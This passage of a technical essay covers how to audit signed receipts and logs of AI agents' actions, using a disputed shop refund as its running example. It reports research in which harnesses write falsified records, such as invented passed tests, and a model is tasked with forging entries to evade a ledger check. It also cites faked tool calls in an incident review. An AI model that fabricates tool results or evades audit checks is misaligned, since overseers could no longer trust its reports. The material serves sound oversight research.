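Another version of the format comes closer to doing that. Its evidence record contains a digest of the arguments and a digest of the agent's *grant*, which is a signed list of what the agent may do. An auditor who has the grant and the arguments can check them against the digests and then work out whether the grant covers the request. This also works for refusals, so the shop can later show that it blocked a request for 499 euros.

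Vaara decisions also include a risk score and the thresholds for allowing and blocking an action. The auditor can compare the score with the thresholds, but needs the scoring software and its inputs to check the score itself.

### Integrity checked, completeness unknown

Step 6 often has a mixed result, because matching links don't rule out truncation. The auditor's report should therefore have separate lines:

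```
signature:     valid, key obtained independently
integrity:     checked, all 4,182 records match
completeness:  unknown, no outside anchor
```

Some Vaara receipts contain a sequence number, starting at 0, and a running count of the receipts so far. If the auditor has receipts 0 to 4 and then 6, receipt 5 is missing. When the shop closes the sequence, it can add a signed *seal* with the total number of receipts. The auditor can then detect receipts missing from the end, unless the shop removed the seal too.

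A gap in the sequence shows that a receipt is missing but not what action it authorised. The seal can limit the possibilities by including the most serious class of action in the sequence. This class is in the evidence record, which the signature protects only through its digest. An agent could therefore relabel an irreversible action as harmless without invalidating the signature, and a program that reads the class before recomputing the digest could accept the false label.

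A verifier can make a similar mistake with Farley's format. A receipt with no link to an earlier one may be the first in a chain, or it may never have been part of a chain, and Farley forbids verifiers to guess which.

With an outside anchor, the auditor could report that no records are missing up to a certain point. The auditor still could not tell whether the agent took actions that never produced a record.

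### Three kinds of replay

Evaluating the policy again, as in step 8, is one of three things that people call *replay*:

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What it needs | Is the result the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the policy decision | the policy engine | the request, the policy and any other data the policy used | yes, if the engine is deterministic |
| Rebuilding a run from recordings | the software around the model | every recorded model and tool response | yes, if that software is deterministic |
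| Running the model again | the model, and perhaps the tools | the same model, prompt and settings | often not |

To repeat a policy decision, the auditor must use the policy and data from September. In Fatmi's example, the policy holds an email for human approval. Replaying the same action with the same policy and state gives the same result, but a stricter policy or a changed state gives "DENY". If the auditor used the shop's December policy, a genuine "allow" might look false. The record in Fatmi's example contains only a digest of the state, so the shop would also have to keep the state itself.

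Policies can also look up data while they run. For example, the refund policy might fetch the delivery date from the courier's web service. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, can store such responses in its logs, according to its *Decision Logs* documentation. If an entry with these responses is too large to upload, the engine drops them and tries again. The decision stays in the log, but the auditor may no longer be able to repeat it. A receipt should mark the omission, or the auditor may think the policy used no outside data.

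### Rebuilding a run from recorded responses

To rebuild everything the agent did, the harness needs the old responses from the model and the tools. ActiveGraph, Nakajima's software for rebuilding an agent from its log, stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the available tools. It stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. When the same request comes up during replay, ActiveGraph returns the stored response, so a replay of the refund doesn't pay the customer twice.

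ActiveGraph has two replay modes. *Permissive replay*, the default for loading a run, takes the recorded events from the log and uses stored responses wherever the requests match. If a developer has edited a prompt, the request no longer matches, so ActiveGraph calls the model again and records the answer as a new event. *Strict replay* runs the agent's functions again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

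Strict replay can expose a function that secretly reads the clock, which ActiveGraph's determinism contract forbids. Suppose such a function calculates how long ago the courier delivered order A-1017. It ran on 14 September, nine days after delivery, and the auditor replays it on 14 December:

```
recorded: {"type":"refund.checked","days_since_delivery":9}
replayed: {"type":"refund.checked","days_since_delivery":100}
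```

Strict replay stops at this event, so the developer knows where to look. Permissive replay passes because it reuses the recorded 9. But a strict replay on the afternoon of 14 September would also have passed, since the function would have calculated 9 again. So a successful strict replay does not prove that a run is reproducible, although Nakajima says it does. Developers can catch more of these faults by moving the test computer's clock forward before replaying.

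ActiveGraph comes with an example that researches three fictional companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and finishes in under 30 seconds. It needs no model access because every response comes from recorded files called *fixtures*. Nakajima reports byte-identical logs for this example, but they are evidence only about the software around the model, not about whether a live model would give the same 103 answers again.

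Syed and Silaghi's Pollard has a strict mode that stops if it can't find a stored result. In 155 test replays, it never called the original model or tool, and it rejected all 60 stored results that the researchers had altered. Pollard also has a hybrid mode that makes a live call when a result is missing. This is convenient during development, but during an audit the live call could pay out another 49.90 euros. An auditor should use strict mode, preferably on a computer without access to the payment service.

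Recorded runs can also be used to explore what might have happened under different conditions. ActiveGraph can branch a 200-step run at step 150, reuse the responses from the first 149 steps, and continue with a changed setting. The shop could use this to see how the agent might have replied if the policy had refused the refund. The model runs live from the branch onwards, so the shop sees only one possible continuation.

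### Why the model may answer differently

The auditor might also want to rerun the model to see whether it requests the same refund. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that, given the same message, may ask the customer a question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt ought to give the same answer.

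In practice it often doesn't, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of additions therefore matters:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

Calculating a token's score takes a huge number of additions. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which can change the last bit of the score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that this difference matters when two tokens have almost the same score. The agent might then write "escalate" instead of "refund", which would change everything that follows.

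Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation in answers to the same prompt to server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customer's prompt could therefore get a different answer on a busy afternoon than at night. The lab rejects the common explanation that the main cause is processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

Other differences between servers can also change a model's answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the number and type of graphics processors and the precision of the arithmetic had this effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines *prefix caching*, in which a server saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them later. The researchers sent every request alone, so the batch size couldn't vary, but reusing saved work still changes how many tokens the server processes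 at once, and the answers could differ.

Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, offer modes that are meant to remove this variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by comparing all the scores for the next token bit by bit. The table shows how many comparisons matched when the researchers changed the batch or the way the server split up a long prompt. The rows for vLLM and SGLang use FlashAttention 3, the component that both programs chose by default:

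| Software | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, different splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 |
| SGLang, ordinary mode | 156 of 296 | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 |

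The special modes worked for these batches on the Llama model but not on the Gemma model. Mismatched scores don't always change the answer, since the same token may still rank first. Vosti, the researchers' own software, fixes its calculation methods in advance, whatever the server load. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and the researchers proved mathematically that it is deterministic under stated assumptions. It runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

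Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if, with the model and the whole configuration fixed, the same prompt and random seed give identical scores and tokens. A company that runs its own model could record all of these, but one that rents a model usually can't control the servers.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried to repeat calls to one such rented model by resending identical requests at temperature 1.0 with the same *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices. None of the four calls they could compare gave the same answer, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four calls is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

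Larger tests show that an agent can repeat a decision while taking different steps to reach it. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 synthetic financial cases, running each model three times per case. On average, 94–95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls with the same arguments and results. The requests left the temperature and similar settings at their defaults, so the variation includes deliberate randomness as well as any rounding effects.

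In one of these cases, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. But one run used a different search term to look for earlier fixes and found nothing, while the other two found a summary of 50 similar cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions or the tool names would have missed this difference.

To tell whether a receipt is genuine, the auditor needs to check the recorded request's digest and signature. Running the refund agent again can't show whether the receipt is genuine or false, even if it produces the same refund amount or a different one.

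### Equal hashes with different results

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that replays can differ even when no language model is involved and the starting hashes match. They paused a simulated agent task at 24 points and saved a snapshot at each. They restored each snapshot five times, confirmed that all five copies had the same SHA-256 digest, and let a fixed script finish the task in each copy.

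With every tool working reliably, the copies always behaved the same. The researchers then made tools fail at random:

| Chance that a tool call fails | States where the five copies disagreed | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 0.20 | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A random number generator produces a sequence of numbers, and the program's position in that sequence determined which tool call failed next. The snapshots didn't include this position, so each copy resumed at a different one and different calls failed. The fix was to save the position with the snapshot and restore it before continuing.

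When every copy used the same seed, the five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states but differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that replay worked. Comparing final scores would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded and every run got the same score. The experiment didn't use a model, so it doesn't show how much these differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

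In a second test environment, a hash check did find a fault. The digests differed because the software kept using an old database in memory and silently ignored the restored file. Equal digests, however, show only that the hashed data are equal.

The refund record could have the same kind of gap. Suppose the policy allows each customer three refunds a month, but the decision body doesn't include how many the customer has already had that month. The engine denies a fourth refund, but when the auditor replays the decision from the recorded inputs, the result is "allow". This happens even though every digest and signature is valid and the shop hasn't lied. The shop could find such gaps early by replaying each day's decisions that night, while the missing number is still easy to look up.

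### What one set of logs left out

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyses 2,957 recorded runs of financial agents and lists several problems with its own logs:

- They recorded the names of the tools but did not consistently keep the arguments and results. In such a log, refunds of 49.90 and 499 euros could look the same.
- When an agent's decision changed between runs, the test software rewrote the logs and replaced the tool results with empty lists. The cases that most needed explaining therefore lost their evidence.
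- If the software couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it recorded a default such as "investigate". Nothing in the log separated these defaults from decisions by the model.
- For the Claude models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests had never included a temperature.

Hashing and signing these logs would have protected the wrong temperature as well as the correct data. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings the experimenter requested and those the software sent. A missing result should also look different from an empty one, because an empty list may mean the tool found nothing.

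Repeating the runs doesn't necessarily expose gaps in their records. In a test for *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. The repeated runs of each case had made identical calls, so their records still agreed perfectly after the deletions.

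## What a valid receipt proves and what it does not

Suppose the auditor's checks on order A-1017 all succeed, and an outside party holds an anchor from September. Each check supports a narrow conclusion:

| Successful check | What follows | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The record matches a digest | These are the bytes that someone hashed earlier | The shop replaced both the record and the digest, if it kept both |
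| The signature is valid | Someone with the shop's private key signed these bytes | The shop signed a false record, or signed a new version last week |
| The chain is intact | Nobody edited, removed or swapped a record without also rewriting everything after it | The shop removed the latest records, or rewrote the chain and signed it again |
| The log matches an outside anchor | The log existed up to that record when the shop anchored it, and nobody has changed that part since | The shop wrote false records before the anchor, removed later ones, or anchored a second log elsewhere |

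Together, these conclusions mean that someone with the shop's key had recorded an approval of 49.90 euros by the time of the September anchor. They depend on the hash function and signature algorithm being secure and on the auditor having the right public key.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the approval came before the payment. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions locally, supplies each receipt with the day's chain up to the relevant entry. That establishes the entry's place in the supplied chain, but the receipt can't independently prove that the host computer kept accurate records or acted in the recorded order, so a shop could pay first and write the approval afterwards.

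Even with all four checks, the auditor can't conclude any of the following:

- **The content was true when the shop wrote it.** The harness may have recorded 49.90 euros but asked the payment service for 4.90.
- **The refund reached the customer.** An "allow" is permission, and even a record of the payment is only the signer's account of it.
- **The log contains every action.** The agent may have made another refund through a tool that writes no receipts.
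- **A person understood what they approved.** A manager may have clicked "approve" on forty refunds without reading them.
- **The policy was good.** The rules may have allowed refunds to any bank account, including a fraudster's.
- **The record explains why the model acted.** Even if the shop kept the model's reasoning, a digest would show only that the text hasn't changed.

In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman of the software vendor JFrog propose signed records that link agents' sessions to the code they change. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

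*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for online shops that deal with AI agents, considers a dispute about refund terms. The agent's own record shows only that the agent reports having seen the terms. An offer signed by the shop shows that the shop committed to them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* calls this "non-repudiation, not truth", where *non-repudiation* means that the signer can't credibly deny having made the statement.

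The benchmark takes its grades of evidence from *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for settling agents' transactions. Self-reports are the weakest grade, followed by the agent's own signature, then outside witnesses and receipts. Above these are attestations from specially protected computers and cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct.

Stronger evidence that an agent took an action doesn't show that the action was right. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan give the example of an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The agent may have had permission, the payment may have gone through, and the airline may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so every receipt could be accurate even though the flights are wrong.

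### When a receipt names an authority

Suppose the refund receipt includes this entry about a fraud check:

```
{"dimension":"compliance","state":"satisfied","source":{"authority":"Example Fraud Check","ref":"check/8812"}}
```

The shop's signature covers the entry, so nobody else can change it unnoticed. But the shop wrote the name "Example Fraud Check" itself, and that company may never have seen the order. Farley warns that such an entry is only the receipt signer's claim, however trustworthy the named authority is. Including the authority's genuine key identifier doesn't prove that it was involved either, since anyone can copy the identifier.

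Under the Acta draft, a verifier may count the entry as independent evidence only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The entry contains a signature from the authority.
2. The verifier gets the authority's public key from outside the receipt, and it matches the key identifier in the entry.
3. The verifier has separate grounds for believing that the receipt signer doesn't control that key.
4. The signature is valid for the claim in the entry.

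Without the third condition, the shop could sign the fraud check with its own key and appear to have an outside witness. The verifier could catch this by rejecting entries signed with the receipt's key, but the shop could create a second key and call it "Example Fraud Check". The verifier therefore needs to know who controls the key that signed the check.

Even a genuine signature from the fraud-checking company has limited value, because it doesn't cover the rest of the receipt. The shop could put the same signed result into a hundred receipts without breaking the format's rules, so the auditor still has to find out whether check 8812 was about order A-1017.

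The draft also requires software to display independently verified evidence differently from the signer's own claims. If a screen shows a green tick beside both, the reader can't tell which was independently verified.

### Three possible verdicts

An auditor usually has to judge a claim about many actions, such as "every refund followed our policy". Zhao examines such claims in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026).

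Zhao calls a claim *auditable* only if someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four. "Every refund the agent issued in September followed version 3 of the refund policy" specifies the policy, actions and period, but the shop still has to name the records and the rule.

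If these things are fixed in advance, the shop can't choose the easiest version of its claim after seeing the evidence. Zhao borrows the idea from professional auditing, where an auditor, before accepting a job, checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

For a claim that every action followed a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation by an action the claim covers.
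- *Supported* means that there is evidence that the records include every such action, and that each one followed the policy.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Nian and colleagues, whose earlier work Zhao builds on, prove that if no relevant record contains a field that a policy needs, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied. For example, if refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval, a log without amounts can't show which refunds needed approval, however many entries it has.

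### The same records from two different histories

Zhao's main argument uses a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take. There may also be independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, that accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.

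Now consider two possible Septembers at the shop:

| | What the agent did | What its log contains |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Refunds A and B, both within the policy | A and B |
| World 2 | Refunds A and B, and refund C, which broke the policy | A and B |

Suppose an agent's log is the same in two worlds. In World 1, every refund followed the policy, and in World 2, at least one did not. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict on whether every refund followed the policy in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can only answer "undecidable".

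This is the *same-records lemma*, and the previous paragraph is essentially its whole proof. It applies whenever two histories leave the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Zhao draws three corollaries from it.

The first is about coverage. Suppose that, whatever the agent did, it could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. Then no auditor can correctly answer "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the records would be the same in a possible world where the agent committed one more violation and the audited party left it out of its log, so the lemma applies.

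If the policy requires a person to approve each refund and its amount, and the independent records don't show this for one refund, they can't support a claim that the policy was followed. The same records could exist even if nobody had approved that amount. A click recorded by the agent's own software isn't enough, because the audited party writes that record too. Even an independently recorded approval would show only that someone with a certain account gave permission, not that they understood the request.

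The last corollary separates *integrity* from *completeness*. Signatures, hash chains and anchors for the shop's log don't change the verdict, even if the shop anchors the log every second. In World 2, the shop signs A and B, links them correctly and anchors the result, but refund C never enters the log, so everything verifies exactly as it does in World 1.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, independently arrive at almost the same principle. Their work is about evaluations of AI agents that trade with each other. They call evidence *sufficient* for a claim if any two runs that leave the same evidence also give the same answer:

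```
for all runs r1 and r2:
    if evidence(r1) = evidence(r2), then claim(r1) = claim(r2)
```

Zhao's two worlds break this rule. Zhu and Chang also applied the rule to 12 claims about their own trading experiments. A generic signed receipt wasn't sufficient for any of them because it left out details needed to recalculate the results. Their own format was sufficient for all 12, but they had designed it for those claims.

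### One violation is easier to show than none

An auditor can contradict the shop's claim with one refund that broke the policy. If the policy limits refunds to 100 euros, an authenticated record of a 499-euro refund by the agent is enough, even if other records are missing from the log.

If the violation is a missing approval, the auditor also needs a complete record of approvals for the relevant period. Otherwise, the approval may have existed but been lost. Zhao proves that if the policy covers the action and a complete, independent approval log contains no matching approval, a finding of "contradicted" is justified in every world that could have produced those records.

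To support a claim that an agent never broke a rule, an auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any violation. A thousand correct receipts don't provide this, because the agent may have broken the rule in an action that has no receipt. An independent record isn't always enough either, because if the agent can pay through two services, one service's record may be accurate and still omit a prohibited refund made through the other.

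Zhu and Chang make some omissions visible by fixing in advance which records should exist. They signed and timestamped a list of 30 planned trades before the first trade ran. Their verifier reported full coverage when it had all 30 final receipts, and inconclusive coverage when they withheld one.

A shop can number each return when the customer registers it and anchor those numbers outside the company, even though it can't list next month's refunds in advance. Each return would then need a recorded outcome, so anyone checking could spot a missing one. This wouldn't reveal a refund issued without a registered return. Zhu and Chang's system similarly can't detect trades that never reach its registration component. In their prototype, one operator also controlled all the signing keys.

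The operator of a public log can withhold receipts too. *Notarized Agents* describes an operator who returns ten matching receipts when there are twenty. Each of the ten comes with a valid proof that it is in the log, but these proofs don't show whether the operator returned all the matches.

### Three logged emails and a fourth

Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" from an agent that summarises documents and sends them out.

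The auditor first has to specify that the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under version 3 of policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries and hashes each attachment.

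Zhao considers five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Matching entries in all three logs for email tx-19 | This email followed the policy |
| C | A delivery record for email tx-23 and a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no approval in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
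| D | An agent record for email tx-31 that names no approval, and a gap in the server's log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway record with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In State A, the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it did. In State B, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and attachment hash match, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. To verify the claim about all of March, the auditor would still have to check every other email the same way.

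State C shows why an approval button can be misleading. The agent's interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account, but the policy required an approval from the authorisation server. The record shows that the email didn't meet the policy, which is enough to contradict the claim, even though the user may have intended to send it.

In State D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. The surviving records show no approval, but a person may have given one. Zhao therefore doesn't count the email as a violation. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

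State E is the most important case for receipts. The agent's log has three entries, every signature is valid and every link matches, so an auditor with only this log would find nothing wrong. But the gateway shows that four emails with attachments left the firm from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email through a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for the email, but the auditor can't call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. A gateway record of the sending program would help identify the sender. An outside anchor would show whether someone had rewritten the log after a certain time, but not who sent the email.

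The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete records, re-sign the shortened log and count the wrong verdicts. Zhao also cites the Hearsay experiments, in which a hash chain over an agent harness's own log detected none of the planted omissions and fabrications.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. The review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

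*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) offers a partial defence in which the software around the model carries out each tool call and signs the receipt with a key the model can't access. If the model claims to have made a refund and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software can detect the fabrication. This doesn't protect the customer from a dishonest shop, which controls both the software and the key.

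If log entries could be fabricated, the auditor would have even more possible histories to rule out, so the signed log still wouldn't distinguish the two Septembers. The March claim would also be harder to contradict. In State C, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If that log entry could be false, a person might have sent the email from the shared account, so the auditor would need an independent record of the sender before calling the claim contradicted.

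Zhao's model also doesn't cover a shop that records a refund it never paid so that the customer's complaint appears settled. If the false entry follows the refund policy, it doesn't disprove the claim that every refund followed the policy. But it could make it look as though every promised refund was paid, and only a record from outside the shop can test that.

Whether a writer is independent depends on who is in the dispute. In the email example, three groups inside one firm supply the records. Those records may be enough for the firm's own auditors when they examine the team behind the agent. A customer in a dispute with the whole firm has little reason to treat its IT department as independent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz admit that their auditing architecture can't handle collusion between everyone involved, or an outside service that refuses to record what happened.

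The lemma also allows no wrong verdicts. Ordinary auditors accept some risk of error and often check a sample, an approach Zhao deliberately leaves aside. The shop's auditor could make unannounced test purchases, request refunds and check whether each one appears in the log. If all 200 did, the auditor would have good reason to trust the log, but not proof that it was complete. An operator who could recognise the test customers could still cheat.

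### What an early account is worth

People who build receipts can accept these limits and still argue that receipts are useful. RFC 9943, published on the IETF's standards track in June 2026, makes this case for SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture for logs of signed statements about products such as software. The RFC acknowledges that transparency doesn't stop anyone from signing a false statement. It argues that transparency still holds signers accountable, because others can examine the statement later and the signer can't quietly withdraw it.

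In the refund dispute, suppose the shop sends the customer a signed receipt in September with "allow", the order number and 49.90 euros. In December, the shop can no longer credibly claim that the policy refused the refund or that the amount was 4.90 euros. The two sides can still disagree about whether the payment arrived, which the receipt doesn't prove but a bank statement can help settle.

Timing matters because in September the shop doesn't know which customers will complain. To lie in advance, it would have to choose which refunds to misreport and keep later emails, accounts and receipts consistent with the lie. Several signed accounts also make contradictions easier to find. If the shop's receipt shows a completed payment and the payment service's receipt shows a rejection, at least one is wrong.

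This works well against a shop that decides to lie later, but less well against one that records false refusals from the start. In the second case, the customer needs a record that contradicts the shop's, and someone has to compare the two. A shop that neither sends the receipt to the customer nor anchors it elsewhere can also wait until December to decide what to sign.

RFC 9943 also argues that reputable signers have a reason to review their statements carefully. This is plausible for a company that signs a statement about each software release, but much weaker for a harness that signs thousands of receipts a day without anyone reading them first. A faulty harness can sign false amounts for weeks without anyone intending to lie.

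The reply doesn't cover actions that left no receipt, because there is no early statement to contradict. A contract could treat any refund without a receipt as unauthorised and make the agent's operator bear the loss. But the other party would still need to discover the refund, and they couldn't do so from the operator's receipts.

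## Comparing receipts with a record the agent does not write

Zhao proved that checks on the shop's own log can't rule out a missing refund. When the payment service sends 49.90 euros to a customer, it makes an entry in its own log regardless of what the shop's harness records, so a refund missing from the shop's receipts may still appear in the service's log. A party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions is called a *second writer*.

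*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second writer adds to the records of programming agents. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did.

### Records with only one writer

The researchers used language models to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one, although three kept an append-only log, in one case with a checksum that the software computes itself. The other thirteen kept nothing similar. One model had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and another from a different company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked only verdicts about other properties, so this finding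 depends on the models' judgments.

For the main experiments, the researchers ran five of the frameworks (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with a limit of seven minutes per run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 140, and GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the frameworks.

In 28 further runs, aider was made to write a false record as it worked. In 14 it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a claim that every test had passed, which the model had never written. All 28 hash chains verified because the harness had hashed the false records and nobody changed them afterwards.

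SWE-agent's records had gaps even without interference. With GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing, spread over 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent accepts one call at a time. If the model sends several calls in one reply, or a call with an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This explains 35 of the 37 missing calls.

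The harness had refused those calls, so the gaps don't hide completed actions. An investigator would still want to know that a refund agent had asked for 499 euros before it asked for 49.90. Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot a false record from its contents. Three models that read the records of the Claude-driven runs correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code.

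The models were much worse at detecting tampering. The researchers took 115 records and changed one item in a copy of each. They removed something, rewrote it (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added something that never happened. The readers judged the copies and the originals in separate sessions:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
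| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but would be hard to use in an audit. If one record in a hundred were false, it would have a good chance of finding that record but would also raise about 41 false alarms. Omissions were particularly hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the copies with something removed, hardly more than the 20% of untouched records it flagged.

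The researchers then asked Claude and DeepSeek whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It caught the invented statement all 14 times. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 records with the invented statement, but also 11 of 14 honest records, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. The researchers asked them whether each passage they quoted rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. Claude answered yes for 87% of its passages, Gemini for 96% and DeepSeek for 94%. A mechanical rule that checked who had written each passage gave figures of 69%, 41% and 48%.

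These results apply to fairly careful forgeries, and clumsier changes would be easier to notice. Before the test, the researchers had improved their alteration program until another session of Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to send requests to the model and act on files and programs, whatever it writes down. Dai and colleagues used a proxy to log every request to the model and every reply, and used the surrounding sandbox to log the programs that started and the files that changed. The harness had no control over the resulting *ledger*.

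A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission, and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. The program compared pieces of text, tool arguments and tool outputs, so it needed a short set of rules for each record format and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged for invented or rewritten content |
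|---|---|---|
| The 115 pairs the readers judged, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| 115 new pairs in five formats, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later GPT-5.5 runs of cline and opencode, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs with all rules fixed beforehand are the best evidence, because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules to fit them. The program also flagged all 199 clean records when it compared them with the ledger of a different task, so the rules weren't too lenient to raise an alarm.

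The zero false alarms apply only to the search for invented or rewritten content. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent and all with calls that really were missing. It did not flag four other SWE-agent runs with missing calls. The figure of 52 out of 56 depends on a correction. The original scoring program couldn't properly read opencode's exported database and found 3 of the 8 opencode omissions, while a corrected reading found all 8.

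The researchers next gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how often. After a one-line correction to count repeats, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

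The proxy alone wasn't enough when the harness also gave the model false results. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the false result appeared in both the record and the model traffic. The change took effect in 11 runs. The sandbox had separately recorded each test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and these codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs.

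The ledger can't confirm the prompts that a harness claims to have received from a user. It also can't confirm the output of a run's last tool call, because that output never goes back to the model and the sandbox records only the call's exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was in such an output. In the refund example, the last output might well be the payment service's "rejected", the line a dishonest shop would most want to change. The tests also covered only short programming tasks on computers run by one research team, not months of payments between companies.

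### Comparing digests for the refund

The shop and the payment service can make the comparison much simpler by agreeing on a canonical form. Each of them builds this object from the refund request and hashes it:

```
{"amount_minor":4990,"currency":"EUR","order":"A-1017","return":"RET-88"}
```

If both sides use JCS, they get the same digest, H19, without exchanging logs. The object contains no times or sequence numbers, since each side has its own. It also leaves out the policy digest and the customer's complaint, which the payment service never receives.

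An auditor can then compare the two lists of digests. H20 is the digest of the same object with 490 cents instead of 4990:

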